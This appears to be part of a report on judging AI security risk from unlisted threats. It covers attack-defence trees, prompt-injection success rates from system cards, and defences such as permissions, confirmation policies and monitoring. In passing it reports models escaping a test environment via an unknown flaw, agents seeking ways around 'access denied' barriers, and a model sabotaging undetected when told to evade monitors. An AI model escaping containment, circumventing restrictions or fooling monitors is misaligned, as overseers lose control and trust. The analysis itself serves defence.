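A stronger objection to CVSS is that it has no metric for an attack's success rate, which Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding. A jailbreak that works once in 100 tries could get the same score as one that works every time. No scheme of this kind can help with an unlisted threat either, because someone has to describe an attack before anyone can score it.

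### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree starts with an attacker's goal and works backwards through the steps that lead to it. Each defence is attached to the steps it makes harder. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) accept that CVSS distinguishes poorly between individual attacks, but argue that it becomes useful when applied to whole attack paths. They draw three trees for a healthcare assistant, where the attacker's goals are to interfere with treatment, leak patients' records and stop staff from accessing those records.

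Each step gets the part of a CVSS score that measures how easy it is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The attack vector (AV) score is higher if the attacker can work remotely, the attack complexity (AC) score if the attack is simple, the privileges required (PR) score if the attacker needs no account, and the user interaction (UI) score if no user has to do anything. The exploitability score (E) is 3.89 in the easiest case. Where an attacker can choose between steps, the attack tree uses the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest step. Where the attacker needs every step, it uses the lowest score, because the hardest step determines how difficult the path is.

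In the tree for interfering with treatment, a prompt injection has two stages. The attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, by hijacking a user's login, infecting a user's computer, being a malicious user, stealing an API key or intercepting the connection. Infecting a computer is the easiest of these and scores 3.89. The attacker then injects the text, which also scores 3.89, so the whole path has the same score. Adding 3.60 for the harm to patients gives a CVSS score of 7.5 after rounding up.

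The company can now compare defences. Making all five ways in harder, for example with stronger logins and better protection of staff computers, lowers the path score from 3.89 to 1.62. Guarding only the injection stage lowers it to 2.22. Nagaraja and Bahsi put human approval at the highest of their four cost levels, but adding it to a system that already has both kinds of defence does not lower the score further, because the score depends only on the harder stage.

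This is much better than a plain list because it shows how steps combine. But Nagaraja and Bahsi took the steps from a threat list they had compiled earlier using STRIDE, MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's top ten. They took each step's score from a similar flaw in the CVE register, or estimated it by analogy if there was none. A new class of attack is therefore likely to be missing from both the threat list and the register.

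Leaving one step out of the tree can make the calculated risk too low. If the company has hardened all five ways in, but there is a sixth that is as easy as infecting a computer was before the hardening, the path score rises from 1.62 back to 2.22. The published tree seems to have such a gap. It places indirect injection behind the same five ways in, but someone who poisons a medical reference work that the assistant consults needs none of them. Stronger logins therefore lower the calculated risk of this attack even though they don't prevent it.

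The scores also bunch together, with 13 of the 15 branches in the published tables scoring 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose serious threats and assumed no defences, and that the scores spread out once a company adds some. They also leave monitoring out of the calculation because it doesn't make any attack harder. A company that chose defences by score alone would never pay for monitoring, even though it might reveal an attack missing from the tree.

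### What system cards report

A company that buys access to a model can seldom attack it on the same scale as its developer, so it relies on the system card. In this document, the developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards (filters and other software around the model) at release. The table gives some of Anthropic's results for prompt injection. Anthropic reported the results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported those for the two later models.

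| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Up to 100 per test environment, each counted separately | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

A model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. An attacker with 200 attempts always failed against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment but usually succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. A buyer who read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of deploying the model to operate a graphical interface.

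The table also appears to show that Opus became worse at resisting attacks on coding agents between versions 4.6 and 4.8. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether it did or whether the later attacks were just better. VentureBeat reports that the later attacks came from an adaptive tool made by Gray Swan.

In the browser result for Opus 4.5, 1.4% of individual attacks worked, but this doesn't show how many environments had at least one successful attack. With 100 independent attempts in each environment, about 76% of environments would, but the figure could be far lower if the successes were all in a few environments.

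Comparisons between developers are even riskier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. With safeguards on and 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5, also using a Gray Swan benchmark and 15 attempts. It would be risky to conclude from these figures that Astra is about four times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

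But Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests must have differed. If OpenAI's version was harder for every model by the same proportion, which nobody has shown, Astra would have scored about 6.3% on Anthropic's. Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than Astra, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Comparing models within one test is safer than comparing them across tests. In the results that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The rate for Sonnet 5, another current Anthropic model, was 5.9%, so a buyer who switches from Opus 5 to another model from the same developer can't assume the lower rate still applies.

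Progress over a longer period also looks substantial. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The attacks may have changed since then, so changes in the test could explain part of the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.

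Astra did much better in OpenAI's own tests than in Gray Swan's. In OpenAI's tests, it resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is about 3%, compared with 8.5% in Gray Swan's test. One likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses it in these tests. A model can learn to resist one attacker very well and still be weaker against people who try different attacks.

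A developer can also retire a test. OpenAI has dropped two older sets of prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. One of the sets covered connectors, which link a model to outside services. Dropping them is reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't show which is better. But without those results, readers of the new card can't tell whether Astra has become worse at those tasks.

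Risk also depends on the attacker's position. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom worked when typed directly into a chat, but worked more often when they came through tools and outside content. The result for direct attacks is of almost no use to someone buying an email assistant, because the assistant reads messages from outside senders.

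Buyers also need to know whether they will get the safeguards the developer tested. Anthropic notes in its card for Opus 5 that the claude.ai system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the API may have to add such protection itself.

A buyer can reasonably infer from a good card that a model resists the tested attacks, in the tested setting, better than its predecessor did. The card can't supply the probability, such as 1% or 5%, for an expected-loss calculation, because that also depends on how often attackers try and what the buyer's agent can reach. A low success rate for prompt injection is also weak evidence about other vulnerability classes. One Anthropic card lists a live bug bounty alongside tests of coding, computer use and browser use, and outside participants in a bounty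 may try methods that the developer would not have chosen.

### The decision about browser agents

Deployment decisions are especially difficult for browser agents, which read pages that anyone can write and often act through accounts the user is already logged in to. Developers released these agents while admitting that prompt injection remained a problem. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it might never be fully solved, and Anthropic called it far from solved when it moved Claude for Chrome beyond a research preview. The research firm Gartner advised companies in December 2025 to block AI browsers for the time being.

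Anthropic's figures support its choice to begin with a preview. The original safeguards reduced the success rate of Anthropic's later internal attacker against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.7% with the original safeguards and to 2.0% with the improved ones. A wide release at the start would have left many more people with the weaker safeguards.

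By July 2026 the results were much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat's headline figure for the previous model, Opus 4.8, was 31% before safeguards. Zero successes in 129 is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The scenarios aren't a random sample of what users meet, since a tester had to think of each one. Even if they were, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

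In the same month, Manifold Security published the forged-click attack in Claude for Chrome. The attack uses no text written for the model, so a perfect score for prompt injection would not have covered it. A company that had set its browser agent's risk to zero based on the new results would have made the same mistake as in the invented example, but with a real ninth threat.

An IT department can apply Gartner's advice without judging any test results. But a complete ban gives up all the benefits of using agents, and newer results make it harder to justify than it was in 2025. For many companies, a better rule would depend on what the agent can reach. An agent that reads public websites in a separate browser, with no saved passwords or logged-in accounts, can do only limited harm. An agent with access to the payroll system could cause a very large loss, so even an attack success rate well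 below 1% might be too high.

### Law and insurance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave. The article lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, model flaws, and attacks on confidentiality.

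This list is open, because the general duty covers vulnerabilities of every kind and, under the Act, a provider's measures "shall include, where appropriate" defences against the named attacks. A provider therefore couldn't ignore prompt injection just because it isn't listed separately. Proving that a system is secure is harder, because nobody can show that it resists an attack that nobody has described. Assessors may well concentrate on the named attacks because they know how to test them. Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover an ordinary office assistant.

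Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers of digital products to report some vulnerabilities. Sistany (2026) explains in *After Cheap Discovery* that this duty took effect on 11 September 2026 and applies only once someone actively exploits a flaw. The maker then has 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to give a fuller report. A maker that has found and rated a flaw but decided not to fix it doesn't have to report it until an attacker uses it. Buyers therefore can't treat the absence of a report as evidence that the maker knows of no problems.

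Insurance doesn't remove the difficulty either, because an insurer has to price losses from attacks that nobody has listed. Sistany points out that vendors don't even publish how many known flaws they leave unfixed. If a policy excludes losses caused by AI, the company still bears the $50,000 loss from unlisted attacks, so it should read the exclusions before relying on the policy.

### Safeguards that need no complete list

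Narrow permissions are the most direct way to limit a loss, and they can be fairly easy to set up. Nagaraja and Bahsi put stricter access rights and lists of permitted tool calls at the lower cost levels, because these need only local changes. The larger drawback is that the system becomes less useful, as the strict version of CaMeL showed.

Permissions fail when the software that enforces them has a flaw. Before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July 2026, they had to get out of their closed test environment. Sistany reports that they exploited an unknown flaw in the only permitted route out. Someone carefully listing the models' permissions would have included that route and described it as safe.

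Models may also look for ways around a restriction. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent working in an office system met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in these tests were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off controls that might have stopped the agents. Still, the results show why software should enforce a restriction, not just state it in a message to the model.

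Asking a person to confirm important actions can work well, particularly for weaker models. OpenAI tested this with office tasks that were deliberately confusing but always had a safe solution. The confirmation policy specified when the model should stop and ask the user. The table shows how often something went wrong.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
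|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions, but it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. A model can ask for confirmation only if it recognises that an action is risky, and sending data may look like a normal part of the job. Ordinary software that stops every payment until a person approves it would not depend on the model's judgement.

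Even then, the person has to see what they are approving. In Invariant Labs' attacks, Cursor's approval window hid the stolen text. Human approval also costs money, and Nagaraja and Bahsi give it their highest cost level because a hospital would need permanent staff for it. An assistant that asks about everything saves little work, and its users will probably start approving requests without reading them.

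Releasing a model to fewer people limits how many can be harmed by an unknown flaw or can misuse a dangerous capability. In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI distinguishes the default version from one with fuller cybersecurity capabilities, which requires separate access, called Daybreak Blue. Sistany describes a stricter case, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a consortium because it thought a broad release unwise.

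With a limited release, the developer loses sales and learns less. Suppose an attack harms one user in 10,000 each month. A three-month preview with 1,000 users would have about a 26% chance of including at least one victim. The real chance may be lower, because criminals have little reason to attack a product that few people use. A preview without known victims is therefore weak evidence that a wide release will be safe. Limited release also can't prevent harm before release. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal tests.

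Monitoring can catch an attack that no one predicted if it leads to behaviour that looks wrong. OpenAI monitors every tool use by customers' copies of Astra, and says this takes significant computing resources. A similar system inside the company alerts staff, who can stop a task.

The method is becoming less reliable in one respect, because these monitors partly depend on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Astra controls that written reasoning better than Sol did. Astra sometimes carried out sabotage undetected when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke security rules less often than Sol when nobody told it to, so the sabotage result is more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. These monitors would also miss an attack like Whisper Leak, because the model does nothing unusual during it.

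If a serious flaw appears, a company that hosts its own model can switch it off almost immediately. Customers who rely on the model then need another way to do their work, which makes companies reluctant to withdraw a product. For example, employees went on using Copilot during the months that Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak. OpenAI was stricter with its internal work on Astra and paused every task that didn't meet its new safety rules, but that pause didn't affect paying customers. Withdrawing a model also can't recover data that an attacker has already copied.

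### Known flaws that nobody has fixed

Sistany offers a serious objection to spending much effort on unknown threats. AI systems have made it cheap to find flaws in software, so companies now know about more flaws than they can repair. What matters most, on this view, is the share of known flaws that a company fixes before it releases a product. Sistany calls this remediation coverage:

coverage = vulnerabilities fixed / vulnerabilities identified

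No vendor publishes the figure, so Sistany uses data on how organisations repair software they already run. The data come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches and cover flaws that attackers have exploited. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and left 16% untouched, up from 12%. The typical time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations closed the typical case in nine days in both years, so they were not working more slowly, but the number of cases had grown by 78%.

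The flaws that remain in a system are probably worse than average, because companies tend to fix the easiest ones first. Sistany argues that the harder ones are often mistakes in the system's basic design, such as a misplaced trust boundary. Those mistakes can be especially useful to an attacker.

This describes prompt injection well, because the weakness comes from the basic design of language models and companies release products with it anyway. Sistany also counts a flaw as fixed only when it is gone from the product, so a filter that makes attacks less likely isn't a fix. By this standard, prompt injection is still unfixed in Opus 5, even with an attack success rate of 2.0%.

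The objection is persuasive about where most incidents will come from in the next year or two, but less so as a reason to ignore unlisted classes, because coverage counts only the flaws a company has identified. Suppose a company finds 50 flaws and fixes 45 of them, so its coverage is 90%. If its product has 40 more flaws of a kind that its tools don't check for, the company has fixed only half of the total. Sistany partly anticipates this and wants companies to publish what they searched for along with the percentage. That would show when a company had stopped looking for a known class, but it wouldn't reveal a class that nobody knew to look for.

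Companies can sometimes use the same measure to defend against both known and undiscovered attacks. If an email assistant can't make payments, neither a stranger's injected instruction nor an attack that researchers discover next year can make it spend the company's money. A better filter for injected instructions helps only against the known attack.
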